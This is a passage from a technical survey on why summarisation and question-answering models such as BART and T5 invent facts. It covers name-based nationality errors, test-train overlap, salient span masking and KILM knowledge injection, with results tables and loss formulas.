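where d is the difference between a country's two ranks. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.8 for both models, so the countries that a pretrained model could identify from names were mostly the ones it later invented in summaries. The match is looser within Asia. BART did best on Vietnamese names (92%), but Korean names, at 82%, caused the most errors.

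This is good evidence that pretraining contributes to the errors, but Ladhak and colleagues did not change the associations before fine-tuning to see whether the errors changed too. Steed, Panda and colleagues made this kind of change for two classification tasks in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. Reducing the pretrained model's biases did little to make the fine-tuned classifier less discriminatory, and biases in the fine-tuning data explained its behaviour better. The result may not carry over to a model that writes whole sentences instead of choosing among fixed labels. Still, it leaves open how much the outside facts in XSum's reference sentences contribute to BART's errors.

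### Remembering a person or guessing from the name

Tsukahara's name came from Wikipedia, which BART's pretraining text probably included, so BART might have memorized facts about a particular Japanese athlete instead of inferring nationality from the name. Ladhak and colleagues argue that memorization would have produced high error rates for every country, since all the names came from Wikipedia. That argument is weak on its own, because a model can memorize more about people from some countries than others. As a further check, they took names for five countries from a separate list and inserted them into the same biographies. The averages below again leave out pairs from the same country.

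| Origin of the new name | Errors, Wikipedia names | Errors, names from the other list |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 33% | 33% |
| Japan | 33% | 19% |
| China | 16% | 27% |
| Germany | 12% | 4% |
| France | 18% | 3% |

Ladhak and colleagues give the last French figure as 2%. They conclude that memorisation isn't the explanation, since the Asian rates stay high. The Chinese result supports this, because the names from outside Wikipedia caused more errors. The Vietnamese result adds no evidence, because the published figures are identical in every cell and presumably come from the same names. The European rates fell by two thirds or more, which they don't discuss. BART may have memorised facts about some of the French and German people, or the second list may contain less distinctive names. So the check shows that BART can infer nationality from a name alone, at least for Chinese and Japanese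 names, but it doesn't rule out that memorisation contributed to the European errors.

The same ambiguity affects tests of a model's factual knowledge. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) studied BERT, Google's encoder-only model, which fills in masked words. BERT gave French as the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor. The first answer is correct, but a model that relied on the sound of the name would have given it too.

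Poerner and colleagues measured how much guessing from names contributed to BERT's score on LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. They first deleted questions whose answer appears in the name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. For questions about people, they asked BERT which language, city or country each part of the name was common in, and deleted the question if the right answer was among its top three guesses. This removed 56% of the nationality questions. On the remaining questions, the smaller BERT's accuracy was 20.2%, down from 29.2% on the full set.

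They also supplied BERT with information about individuals. Their method takes a vector for each person, learned from Wikipedia's text and links, and converts it into a form that BERT can process like a word, without changing BERT's weights. When this vector replaced the name, accuracy fell by less than a point after the deletions, from 29.1% to 28.2%, and the model predicted French for all five French-speaking actors in their example. When the vector stood beside the name, accuracy on the remaining questions was higher, at 31.1%, but the model predicted Spanish for one of the five, Sylvia Lopez. Information about a particular person can thus correct a guess from the name, though the model may still guess from the name when both are present.

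Recall and guessing also look different inside a model. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, studied GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They collected confident guesses by using made-up names, which the models could not have learned any facts about. They compared these guesses with correct answers about well-known subjects, excluding answers that the name or the wording of the question might have given away.

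They then used causal tracing, which scrambles the model's representation of the name, restores one internal state at a time and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. For recalled facts, this recovery peaked clearly in the middle layers at the last token of the name, while for guesses no position stood out. A small classifier trained on these measurements distinguished recalled facts, confident guesses, unconfident guesses and ordinary non-factual text with 72% to 78% accuracy, where chance is 25%. These are decoder-only models, so the results apply to BART only by analogy.

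### Copying, adapters and the error rate

Ladhak and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the errors. The first was to fine-tune BART on different data, either CNN/DailyMail or a New York Times collection, whose summaries stay closer to the article than XSum's. Error rates for the worst-affected countries dropped to roughly 2% with CNN/DailyMail and 6% with the Times, but the rank correlation with the pretrained model's associations remained high, at 0.91 and 0.94.

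The second was to train fewer parameters on XSum. One version of BART used adapters, which are small extra layers inserted into the network, and training adjusted only these layers. In another version, training adjusted only the decoder's last layer.

| Parameters trained | Errors overall | Asian names | European names | Average copied fragment, in tokens | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.9% | 27.1% | 13.1% | 2.05 | 36.4 |
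| Adapters | 6.7% | 12.8% | 8.1% | 1.72 | 35.1 |
| Last decoder layer | 4.6% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 4.67 | 32.6 |

ROUGE-L, like ROUGE-1, measures overlap with the reference summary.

Copying probably accounts for much of the improvement in the last-layer model and in those trained on closer summaries. A model that copies "a former athlete from France" doesn't have to guess the nationality, whatever it associates with the name Tsukahara. The case of PEGASUS is less clear, because it copied more than BART but also had weaker associations on the probe.

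The adapter model doesn't fit this explanation, because it copied less than the fully fine-tuned BART but made about half as many errors. Adapter training left BART's pretrained weights unchanged, so it did not erase the associations stored there, although the new layers could have counteracted them. Compared with adapter training, full fine-tuning may teach BART more thoroughly to add background about people, as XSum's journalists do, but nobody tested that.

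Ladhak and colleagues write that the distribution of errors across nationalities stayed essentially the same under all these changes. The ranking did stay broadly the same, as Asian names always had the most errors and European names usually had the second most. But the ratio of Asian to European errors rose from about two to one in the fully trained model to nearly four to one in the last-layer model.

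The swap test also can't distinguish accuracy from omission. It counts only wrong nationalities, so a summary that calls Tsukahara "a former sprinter" passes, as does one that calls him French. Ladhak and colleagues don't report how often each model stated the correct nationality, so the adapter model may have followed the biographies more closely or mentioned nationality less often.

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, reran the test with a different remedy. During fine-tuning, their method shifts the encoder's output e in the direction that most increases the loss L, and then trains the model to produce the right summary anyway:

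e′ = e + ε · sign(∂L/∂e)

Here ε sets the size of the shift. The aim is to stop small changes in the input, such as a different name, from changing the summary. BART's overall error rate fell from 5.6% to 1.8%, and its error rate for Asian names fell from 13.4% to 4.4%. ROUGE-1 also fell, from 43.5 to 40.0. Gupta and colleagues did not report how much each model copied or how often it gave the right nationality, so the improvement has the same ambiguity as before.

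Gupta and colleagues' ordinary BART made fewer than half as many errors as Ladhak's, although both teams fine-tuned on XSum and used the same biographies. Gupta and colleagues count any nationality that differs from the article's as an error, which should if anything give a higher count. Details of the fine-tuning may explain the gap, and it would be unwise to treat either figure as a fixed property of BART. In both studies, Asian names caused the most errors and European names the next most.

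### Newer models

Gupta and colleagues also tested Flan-T5, a version of T5 that Google further trained to follow instructions. Its base version made errors in only 0.8% of summaries, and in 2.4% of those with Asian names. They suggest that the instruction training helped, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because Flan-T5 and BART also differ in size and pretraining. They left decoder-only models to future work.

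Current models still associate names with origins. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) found that large language models were better than purpose-trained classifiers at predicting nationality, and that their wrong answers often fell in the right region. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on American voter files and reported up to 84.7% accuracy, against 68.2% for a standard statistical method. The models in both studies were asked to guess, so the results don't show that they would do so unprompted. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing that, and found evidence that chat models make assumptions about a user's culture when given the user's name.

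*NameBERT* (2026) looks at the reverse case, in which a model has to supply the name. On 1,041 factual questions whose answer is a person, GPT-4o was right 33.6% of the time. Its wrong names largely matched the correct answers in origin, so it did not simply default to English names when it failed to recall a Japanese one.

For summaries, the nearest comparison with newer models concerns gender and race. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, changed first names, pronouns and titles in news articles to make the people male or female. They then hid names and pronouns in the summaries and had a program guess which version of the article each summary came from. Chance is 50%, and the program was right for about 62% of BART's XSum-style summaries but only 52% to 53% of those by Llama-2 chat models. Changing names to ones typical of Black or white Americans produced a similar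 contrast between the models. BART's summaries included 23 mentions of a "first woman" or "first female" in some post and only one of a "first man". In one, BART invented the detail that Melissa Levin was her company's first female executive.

Llama-2 sometimes made the opposite mistake. When Steen and Markert had changed a well-known person's name, the model could use the rest of the story to restore the original. Mikhail Gorbachev and Richard Nixon were among the names it added most often.

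## Extra training on facts and the answers T5 and BART give from memory

BART gave the Saints captain the wrong first name and invented a Tokyo birthplace for a sprinter. If such errors are guesses that fill gaps in the model's knowledge, training it on the missing facts should reduce them. Most tests of this idea use closed-book questions, and their results differ widely. Extra training in predicting hidden names and dates raised one T5 model's score on trivia questions by nine points, but BART improved by 0.3 points on another test after training on the passages that contained the answers.

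### Salient span masking

T5's ordinary pretraining hides tokens at random. In "Ruth Almond, a British novelist, died on Tuesday", the gap may fall on "died on", which the model can restore without any information about Almond. Salient span masking hides only names and dates. Guu and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for a model that looks up documents, and *Salient Span Masking for Temporal Understanding* (2023) describes the procedure. One program finds the named entities in English Wikipedia, a text pattern finds the dates, and the training hides one of these spans in each sentence. The model can lower its loss only by giving the hidden name or date a higher probability. (Almond's occupation would stay visible, since "novelist" is neither.)

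Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) tried this on T5 in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* They continued T5's pretraining with salient span masking, fine-tuned the model on questions paired with short answers, and compared it with T5 models without the extra pretraining. One of the three test sets, WebQuestions, consists of search queries, as Natural Questions does. The scores are exact match, the percentage of questions for which the model's answer matches a reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles.

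| T5 model | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 29.5 | 32.4 | 36.0 |
| 11 billion parameters | 32.8 | 35.6 | 42.9 |
| 11 billion, with salient span masking | 35.2 | 42.8 | 51.9 |

*Studying Strategically* (2020) points out that changing the masking improved T5 more than increasing its size from 3 to 11 billion parameters, which added about seven points on TriviaQA.

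The additional Wikipedia text T5 saw in the extra stage doesn't explain the gain, because the scores did not improve when Roberts and colleagues hid random tokens in the same sentences.

### Test questions with a twin in the training set

T5 could have learned some of its answers from the questions used for fine-tuning. To measure this, *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) compared the test questions with the training questions. (This is Patrick Lewis, not the Mike Lewis who led the work on BART.) For example, Natural Questions has the test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" and the training question "who played pink in the movie the wall". Annotators checked 1,000 test questions from each dataset and found near-duplicates among the training questions for 32.5% in Natural Questions, 33.6% in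 TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions. For 58% to 72% of the test questions, the answer also appeared among the training answers.

Lewis and colleagues then split the scores on Natural Questions accordingly. The last column is for a simple program that returns the answer to the most similar training question.

| Test questions | T5 11B with salient span masking | BART-large | Most similar training question |
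|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.6 | 26.5 | 26.7 |
| Near-duplicate of a training question | 77.2 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| New question, answer seen in training | 22.2 | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| New question, new answer | 9.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The program can only give answers that appear in the training set, yet its total is slightly higher than BART's. Given their share of the test set, the near-duplicates contribute about 25 of T5's 36.6 points and 22 of BART's 26.5. This T5 had also trained on the development questions, which may be why its total is above 35.2.

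So these totals greatly overstate how many facts the models learned from pretraining. The benefit of salient span masking may still be real, because the T5 models with and without it trained on the same questions, and duplicates would raise both scores. But Lewis and colleagues split the results only for the T5 with salient span masking, so it is unclear how much of the gain fell on new questions. That T5 can't have copied new answers from the training questions, yet it got 9.4% of the questions with such answers right, and 22.0% in WebQuestions, where BART got 1.6%.

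### Hiding names in BART's training text

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) tested salient span masking on BART in *On the Influence of Masking Policies in Intermediate Pre-training*. They trained copies of the model on the same Wikipedia text for up to 100,000 steps. For some copies they corrupted the text as in BART's original pretraining, and for others they hid one name in each passage.

| BART-large | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions |
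|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24.3 | 28.8 | 24.7 |
| More Wikipedia, original damage | 24.3 | 28.3 | 24.9 |
| More Wikipedia, hidden names | 26.3 | 29.8 | 25.3 |

As with T5, training BART on more text in its original format had almost no effect, but hiding names in the training text helped. The gains were much smaller than T5's, at two points on TriviaQA compared with nine.

Even this gain may come partly from the output format. BART writes out the whole text when trained with its original corruption method, but only the missing words when trained with hidden names, which is closer to answering a question. Ye and colleagues trained the smaller BART-base to write only the missing words after hiding random tokens, and it scored 22.9 on TriviaQA, compared with 23.6 with hidden names and 21.8 with no extra training.

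BART did slightly worse at writing sentences after training on short outputs. On Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations about Wikipedia topics, BART-base's word overlap with the human replies was 15.1 before the extra training and 15.2 after more training on text damaged the same way as in its original training. It fell to 14.7 when the model was trained to write only the missing words, whether names or random tokens. The differences are small, but they suggest that a model can get better at short answers without getting better at writing about the same subjects.

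### Facts with only one right answer

Some hidden names are impossible to work out from the rest of the sentence. If training hides the title in "War Horse is an American war film directed by Steven Spielberg", several films would fit, whereas only one person would fit if it hid the director. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge*, kept only examples with one possible answer. They matched Wikipedia paragraphs with facts in Wikidata, which stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. They kept a fact if Wikidata listed just one object for that subject and relation. About 46% of the triples in their smaller dataset failed this test.

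The restriction hardly changed BART-base's closed-book scores compared with ordinary salient span masking. The score stayed at 19.2 on TriviaQA and rose from 22.1 to 22.6 on Natural Questions and from 26.1 to 26.4 on WebQuestions. Li and colleagues then tripled the number of training examples and added two tasks meant to make the model focus more on the relevant clues. This version scored 20.6 on TriviaQA, 23.9 on Natural Questions and 27.3 on WebQuestions, compared with 17.5, 21.3 and 26.6 for the original BART-base.

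BART's answers became more consistent, however. Li and colleagues expressed each fact as a fill-in-the-blank sentence in about nine wordings and checked how often two wordings led to the same answer. They did so 60.1% of the time with salient span masking and 64.7% with the restriction, while accuracy rose only from 43.2% to 44.1%. A wrong answer repeated in every wording also counts as consistent, so the training may have stabilised some errors along with the correct answers.

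Accuracy also rose for facts that did not appear in the extra training text, from 34.3% for the original BART-base to 36.7%. The extra training can't have taught BART those facts. It may have made facts from the original pretraining easier to retrieve, as Li and colleagues suggest, or it may have improved BART's guesses.

### Training on the facts alone

In *SKILL*, Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022) trained T5 on 35.7 million Wikidata triples, such as "Pulp Fiction, award received, Palme d'Or", without putting them into sentences. They hid either the subject or the object of each triple. Half of the training examples were ordinary web text, to preserve T5's general command of language. As a control, they trained other copies on the same amount of web text without the triples.

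| T5 model | FreebaseQA | WikiHop | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million parameters, no extra training | 27.6 | 18.4 | 22.9 | 25.5 |
| Web text only | 28.3 | 19.4 | 25.4 | 25.8 |
| Triples and web text | 28.4 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| 11 billion parameters, no extra training | 45.0 | 24.8 | 42.2 | 32.3 |
| Web text only | 44.1 | 22.2 | 41.0 | 31.1 |
| Triples and web text | 47.3 | 27.7 | 43.5 | 32.7 |

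Wikidata directly contains the answers to most of the questions in FreebaseQA and WikiHop, and the largest model improved most on those two sets. Moiseev and colleagues also trained copies on KELM, a set of English sentences that Agarwal and colleagues had generated from Wikidata, with about equally good results.

Moiseev and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from training on facts, based on a comparison with copies trained on web text. This comparison exaggerates the trend because the extra web text made the largest model worse. Compared with the models that had no extra training, the largest model gained 1.7 points on average and the smallest gained 1.4, though web text alone accounts for most of the smallest model's gain.

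The same method worked much better on a small collection of facts. Moiseev and colleagues trained a T5 with about 800 million parameters on 134,741 triples about films, going through them roughly 380 times. Its score on questions that a single triple answers, such as "What films does Paresh Rawal appear in?", rose from 24.5% to 71.5%. When trained on all of Wikidata, the same model went through the triples only about seven times and scored less than two points above its control on every test. Repetition is probably not the only reason for the difference, because the film questions came from the same collection as the training facts.

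The extra training barely improved T5's answers to questions that combine two facts, such as "Who are the directors of the films written by Laura Kerr?" The score on these questions rose from 32.7% to 33.6%. T5 had learned many of the individual facts but couldn't combine them.

### Training BART on the passages with the answers

T5 and BART were pretrained on a great deal of text, so it is hard to tell where a correct answer came from. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) designed a more controlled test in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* They used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Only about 1% of its test questions have a near-duplicate in the training set. Normally a model is given the passage and picks out the answer, but they trained BART-large on the passages and then asked the questions without them.

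With no training on the passages, BART-large answered 1.5% of the SQuAD questions correctly, compared with 23% to 30% on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The other scores are so much higher because the model could reuse answers from its training questions. On WebQuestions, 604 of its 609 correct answers also occurred among the training answers, and the other five combined words from the training answers and the question. Training on all the passages raised the SQuAD score to 1.8%, or about nine more correct answers out of 2,930.

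Wang and colleagues devised a reciting test to find out whether BART had failed to store the passages or had stored them but failed to use them. They hid every span that answered a question in the passages BART had trained on, then had BART restore the text. In one passage, about a merger of two British broadcasters, BART had to fill in the new company's name, BSkyB, and the year of a later acquisition. A span counted as correct only if BART also reproduced the words after it, up to the next gap or for ten tokens.

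| Passages in training | Spans restored before training | Spans restored after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5% | 87.3% |
| 160 | 5.2% | 72.6% |
| 547 | 3.6% | 66.3% |
| 1,094 | 3.2% | 34.3% |
| 6,020 | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| 20,279 (all) | 2.2% | 2.7% |

BART memorised sets of a few hundred passages fairly well but sets of several thousand hardly at all, so its failure on the full set of questions is unsurprising. Wang and colleagues used the three smallest sets to study whether BART could use the facts it had stored.

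### Reciting without answering

In these experiments, every question was about a passage that BART had trained on. Human judges marked the answers, because exact-match scoring counts replies such as "10th" as wrong when the reference is "10th century".

| Passages | Test questions | Spans restored | Correct answers, no passages | Correct answers, after passages | Correct answers, writing the passage first |
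|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 87.3% | 0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| 160 | 93 | 72.6% | 4.3% | 6.5% | 20.4% |
| 547 | 306 | 66.3% | 4.9% | 6.9% | 11.8% |

After training on 160 passages, BART could restore nearly three quarters of the hidden answers but correctly answered only six of the 93 questions (6.5%). A BART that had never trained on the passages answered four.

Training on questions also damaged BART's ability to recite passages. Afterward, it restored only 10.9% of the spans in the set of 160 passages and 2.4% in the set of 547. Wang and colleagues suggest that this training may have overwritten the stored text, or may have taught BART to give short answers even when the input called for a whole passage.

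To help BART keep the two tasks apart, they put special markers around every passage, question and answer. With these markers, BART still restored 51.4% of the hidden answers after question training with 160 passages, and 16.2% with 547, but it answered only 10.8% and 7.8% of the questions. So forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because with 160 passages BART got most questions wrong even though it could still restore half of the hidden answers.

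Training BART to write out the relevant passage before the answer helped more. When asked what Southern California is often abbreviated as, the ordinary BART gave "Southern California". The retrained one first generated the statement that Southern California is "often abbreviated SoCal" and then gave "SoCal" as its answer. On the 160-passage set, correct answers rose from six to 19 out of 93, probably because the decoder can copy the answer from the sentence it has just generated, much as it would from a passage in the input. Combining this with the markers raised the figure to 21, which still left more than three quarters of the answers wrong.

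Wallat, Zhang and Anand (2023), in *The Effect of Masking Strategies on Knowledge Retention by Language Models*, also found forgetting in T5-small, the smallest model in the T5 family. They trained it on 10,000 Wikipedia passages and then on questions about them. Exact match was 51.2% without the passages, 53.5% after training that hid random tokens and 56.1% after training that hid names. To protect what the model had learned from the passages, they added a penalty to the loss during question training:

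L = L_QA + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_QA is the ordinary loss on the questions, θ_i is a parameter's current value and θ*_i is its value just after the passage training. F_i estimates how much the passage task depends on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Changing an important parameter therefore adds more to the loss than changing an unimportant one. The penalty raised scores by 23.4% on average. Alternating between passages and questions during training, instead of training on one and then the other, had a similar effect.

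These scores are far higher than BART's, but the tests are not comparable. T5-small answered half of the questions without having trained on the passages. Each passage had four to eight computer-generated questions, and Wallat and colleagues divided the questions, not the passages, between training and testing. In their sample passage, about the *Witcher* novels, one question appears twice. The training questions probably revealed many of the test answers.

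### Why T5 gained and BART hardly did

The results depend a good deal on which words are hidden during training. Wang and colleagues hid random tokens when they trained BART on the passages, and Roberts and colleagues found that hiding random tokens did not help a much larger T5 either. But BART-large gained only one or two points when Ye and colleagues hid names, so a better choice of hidden words would probably not have made the SQuAD experiment succeed.

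The near-duplicates explain most of the gap between BART's 1.5% on SQuAD and its scores of 23% to 30% on the other datasets. On questions with new answers, BART-large scored 0.8% in Natural Questions and 1.6% in WebQuestions, close to its SQuAD result.

Size probably matters too. The largest T5 has about 27 times as many parameters as BART-large, and it did much better on questions with new answers. But the two models also differ in their pretraining text and masking, and none of these studies trained the largest T5 on the SQuAD passages. Size can't be the only factor, since a T5 with 800 million parameters learned most of the film facts when it was trained on them hundreds of times.

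That result suggests that repetition matters. Wikipedia often mentions the same fact on several pages, so salient span masking could train T5 on several wordings of it. Wang and colleagues trained BART on isolated passages, most of which probably state a fact only once. *PAQ* (2021) gave BART-large far more repetition by training it on 65 million questions and answers that a program had generated from Wikipedia. The collection often contains several versions of the same question, and the training went through it 70 times. BART's score rose from 26.7 to 33.2 on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions it rose from 26.5 to 32.7, within three points of the largest T5.

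So BART-large can gain a lot from extra training if the facts recur often enough and are already phrased as questions. The *PAQ* experiment doesn't separate the effects of repetition and question format. Overlap may also have contributed, since 9% of the Natural Questions test questions appear word for word in the collection.

Researchers also repeat facts in varied forms when training newer decoder-only models. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) describes training on paraphrases written by other language models. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the cost of paraphrasing by replacing random words in the input and training the model to predict the original text.

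### What exact match leaves out

All the models in these tests answer every question, so a higher exact-match score means fewer answers that fail to match the reference. But answers that don't match aren't always false. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of them and judged only 62% to be real errors. Most of the others were correct but worded differently or missing from the reference list, and some of the questions had no clear answer.

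The score also doesn't measure how many false statements a model would make in a summary or a conversation, where what it mentions isn't fixed in advance and it may name more people and dates than before the extra training. Roberts and colleagues warn that T5 "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure".

Exact match also ignores confidence. Suppose a model has no facts about Ruth Almond and gives the wrong answer "politician" a probability of 0.2. Extra training on facts about other people might raise this to 0.9 without teaching the model anything about her, but the answer would score zero both before and after.

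Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) measured the match between confidence and accuracy for T5, BART and GPT-2 in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* They sorted answers into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is one group of answers, |B_m| is its size, and n is the total number of answers. The error is zero if, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. The models were poorly calibrated, and their confidence was often close to 0 or 1. Asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 gave "respiration" a probability that rounds to 1.00, although the answer is photosynthesis. After fine-tuning to improve calibration, it gave "photosynthesis" 0.83. The questions in this study were either multiple-choice or came with a passage, so the figures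 may not hold for closed-book answers.

An evaluator can also let a model skip the questions it is least sure of and measure its accuracy on the rest. *PAQ* includes this test for a T5-based system that reads retrieved passages. Its accuracy on Natural Questions was 51.4% when it answered every question and 55% when it answered only the three quarters it was most confident about. Running the same test before and after extra training would show whether the model's confidence had become a better predictor of which answers are correct. The studies that trained T5 and BART on Wikipedia text, triples or SQuAD passages report accuracy but not this comparison.

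## KILM: training BART on short descriptions of entities

Xu and colleagues, at Amazon and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, developed KILM (Knowledge Injection into Language Models). It gives BART a name in a sentence and trains it to describe who or what the name refers to. This reverses the task of hiding names in Wikipedia sentences, which trains a model to supply a name that fits the context. KILM's task is closer to how BART makes errors in summaries, where it starts from a name such as Anderson or Tsukahara and adds a false detail.

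### From a hyperlink to a hidden description

The training data comes from Wikipedia, where editors link the names in an article to the pages about them, and most pages have a short description, a phrase that defines the subject. If a page had none, Xu and colleagues used its first sentence instead. The descriptions average about 14 words.

Their main example is the article about *The Joker*, a comic book series "starring the supervillain the Joker". The name at the end of that phrase links to a page called "Joker (character)", whose short description is "Fictional character throughout the DC Universe". A program turns this link into a training sample:

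1. It puts one new marker token before the linked name and another after it.
2. Directly after the name, it inserts the title of the linked page, a separator and the short description, with a further marker at each end of the insertion.
3. It replaces the inserted title and description with a single mask token and leaves the markers in place.
4. BART reads the damaged text and has to write out the complete version, including the hidden title and description.

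BART also has to restore the title because a name can refer to several things. In this article, "Joker" could mean the comic book or the villain, and in other articles "Titanic" could mean the ship or the 1997 film. BART can work out which description to write only from the surrounding text.

KILM sets off the descriptions with new tokens instead of commas or brackets. Commas would be ambiguous, since 378,093 Wikipedia titles contain one, and in a list such as "Estonia, Latvia, and Lithuania" a description between commas would look like another item. The new tokens also let researchers request a description later, by placing them after any name and having BART fill the gap.

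On each pass through the data, the program picks one linked name per extract at random, a different one each time. The rest of the extract goes through ordinary text infilling with the same settings as in BART's original training, but Xu and colleagues dropped the sentence shuffling.

### The combined loss

The loss covers the whole restored text and has three parts:

L = (1 − α − β) · L_copy + α · L_infill + β · L_kn

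L_copy covers the tokens that are visible in the damaged input, which BART only has to repeat. L_infill covers the tokens hidden by ordinary text infilling, and L_kn covers the hidden title and description. If these consist of the tokens k_1, k_2 and so on, and X is the damaged input, then for one sample

L_kn = −Σ_l ln p(k_l | the output so far, X)

The weights α and β depend on how much of the text the ordinary gaps and the description take up. A description adds about 2.6% to a full-length extract, and ordinary infilling hides about 30% of the tokens, so the description should get less than a tenth of the weight of the ordinary gaps. The copying term has the largest weight but adds little to the loss once BART repeats visible text reliably. Xu and colleagues included the copying term to keep BART's writing fluent and to help the model recognise the inserted structure. They kept the infilling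 term so that BART would not lose its original abilities.

As in the Ruth Almond example, BART can lower L_kn either by learning facts about individuals or by learning what descriptions usually look like and guessing the rest.

### A control with plain sentences

Any improvement could come from the descriptions, from the way KILM presents them, or from more training. To separate some of these causes, Xu and colleagues trained another copy of BART-base, called BART+Merge, for the same number of steps on the same kind of Wikipedia text. They included the same descriptions, but as plain sentences such as "Joker (character) is fictional character throughout the DC Universe", and trained the model only with ordinary text infilling.

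BART+Merge differs from KILM in more than the markers. Ordinary infilling usually hides only part of a description. In one of the printed samples, for instance, "fictional character" and "Universe" are still visible in the input. KILM hides the entire description and places it inside an article that mentions the entity. If KILM does better than BART+Merge, any of these differences could be responsible.

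Both models saw the descriptions, so comparing them can't show what the facts themselves contributed. That would require a BART trained further on Wikipedia text without descriptions, which Xu and colleagues did not include. Moiseev and colleagues had a similar control, a T5 trained on web text without the Wikidata facts.

### Data and cost

The main version of KILM uses only the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, which provide 5.70 million extracts. Training took 7,000 steps with 8,192 extracts per step, or about ten passes through the data. This is a small addition to BART's original training, in which Lewis and colleagues used about 70 times as many samples (500,000 steps of 8,000 each).

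The extra training still required a lot of compute for models of this size. On eight V100 GPUs, it took 5 days for BART-base (139 million parameters) and 13 days for BART-large (406 million).

The data has descriptions for more than 2.3 million entities, of which 40.5% appear just once and only 2,526 appear more than 1,000 times. Each pass uses one name per extract, so an entity whose only mention is in an extract with five links would come up about twice in ten passes. T5 learned most of its film facts only after seeing them hundreds of times, so BART probably stored few of the rare descriptions. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) cites a related finding that a model with too few parameters for all its facts stores the frequent ones first.

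Xu and colleagues also trained a version of BART-large on whole articles instead of opening sections. This larger dataset had 7.85 million extracts, and training ran for 50,000 steps over 30 days. They report only one batch size, but at that size the run should have taken about 90 days, because it had seven times as many steps as the run on opening sections. The batches were probably smaller, so it is unclear how many passes this version made over the data.

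### Reproducing the descriptions

Xu and colleagues checked what BART had stored by placing the markers after names in about 10,000 training extracts and about 10,000 new ones. They scored its answers by exact match and by F1, a measure of word overlap where 100 means the same words.

| Model | Exact match, training extracts | Exact match, new extracts | Word overlap, new extracts |
|---|---|---|---|
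| BART-base with KILM | 37.8% | 37.6% | 58.5 |
| BART-large with KILM | 42.6% | 42.8% | 62.7 |
| BART-large, description at the end of the extract | 38.6% | 38.6% | 57.7 |

The model in the last row was trained with each description at the end of the extract instead of next to the name. This arrangement would also work for decoder-only models, which can't use text that comes later, but it led to slightly worse recall.

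BART scores as well on new extracts as on training extracts, so it doesn't need a familiar paragraph to produce a description. But most of the entities in the new extracts also appeared in the training data, so the test doesn't show that BART can describe an entity whose description wasn't in its training data.

The test takes names from articles, so entities that Wikipedia links to often, such as large countries, come up far more than those with a single mention. If BART-base reproduced mainly the descriptions of these frequently linked entities, it could have stored much less than 38% of the 2.3 million descriptions. Xu and colleagues did not break down the results by frequency, so the results don't establish the stored share.

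Some of the matches may be guesses. A sentence about a supervillain in a DC comic reveals most of the Joker's description. The actors Columbus Short and Drew Fuller share the description "American actor", which BART could produce for many names in an article about a Hollywood film. A useful baseline would be a model that had learned the usual form of the descriptions without seeing those of the people in the test.

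### Telling apart entities with the same name

KILM's largest gains came in entity disambiguation, the task of deciding which entity a name refers to. In one example, a text about the Big Blue River mentions "Wabash", which could be the Wabash River or the city of Wabash in Indiana. Xu and colleagues insert the markers after the name and compute how probable BART finds each candidate's title and description. For candidate i, with tokens s_1, s_2 and so on, the score is

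score(i) = Σ_t ln p(s_t | the output so far, X)

and the candidate with the highest score wins. The figures below are averages over six datasets. Each dataset comes with two alternative lists of candidates, one from Le and Titov and one from BLINK, a system built for this task.

| Model | Le and Titov's candidates | BLINK's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 42.7 | 20.4 |
| BART+Merge | 30.9 | 19.3 |
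| BART-base with KILM | 75.3 | 68.2 |
| BART-large | 43.0 | 23.6 |
| BART-large with KILM | 78.9 | 72.5 |
| BART-large with KILM, larger data | 81.7 | 76.2 |
| CM3-large | 79.0 | – |
| BLINK | – | 77.0 |

CM3-large has 13 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as BART-large, and was trained on web pages, including their markup and images. KILM's main version beat it on three of the six datasets and had nearly the same average score, and the version trained on more data beat it on four. Neither model was fine-tuned for the task. However, KILM's training is itself a form of disambiguation, because each hyperlink pairs a name with the page it refers to.

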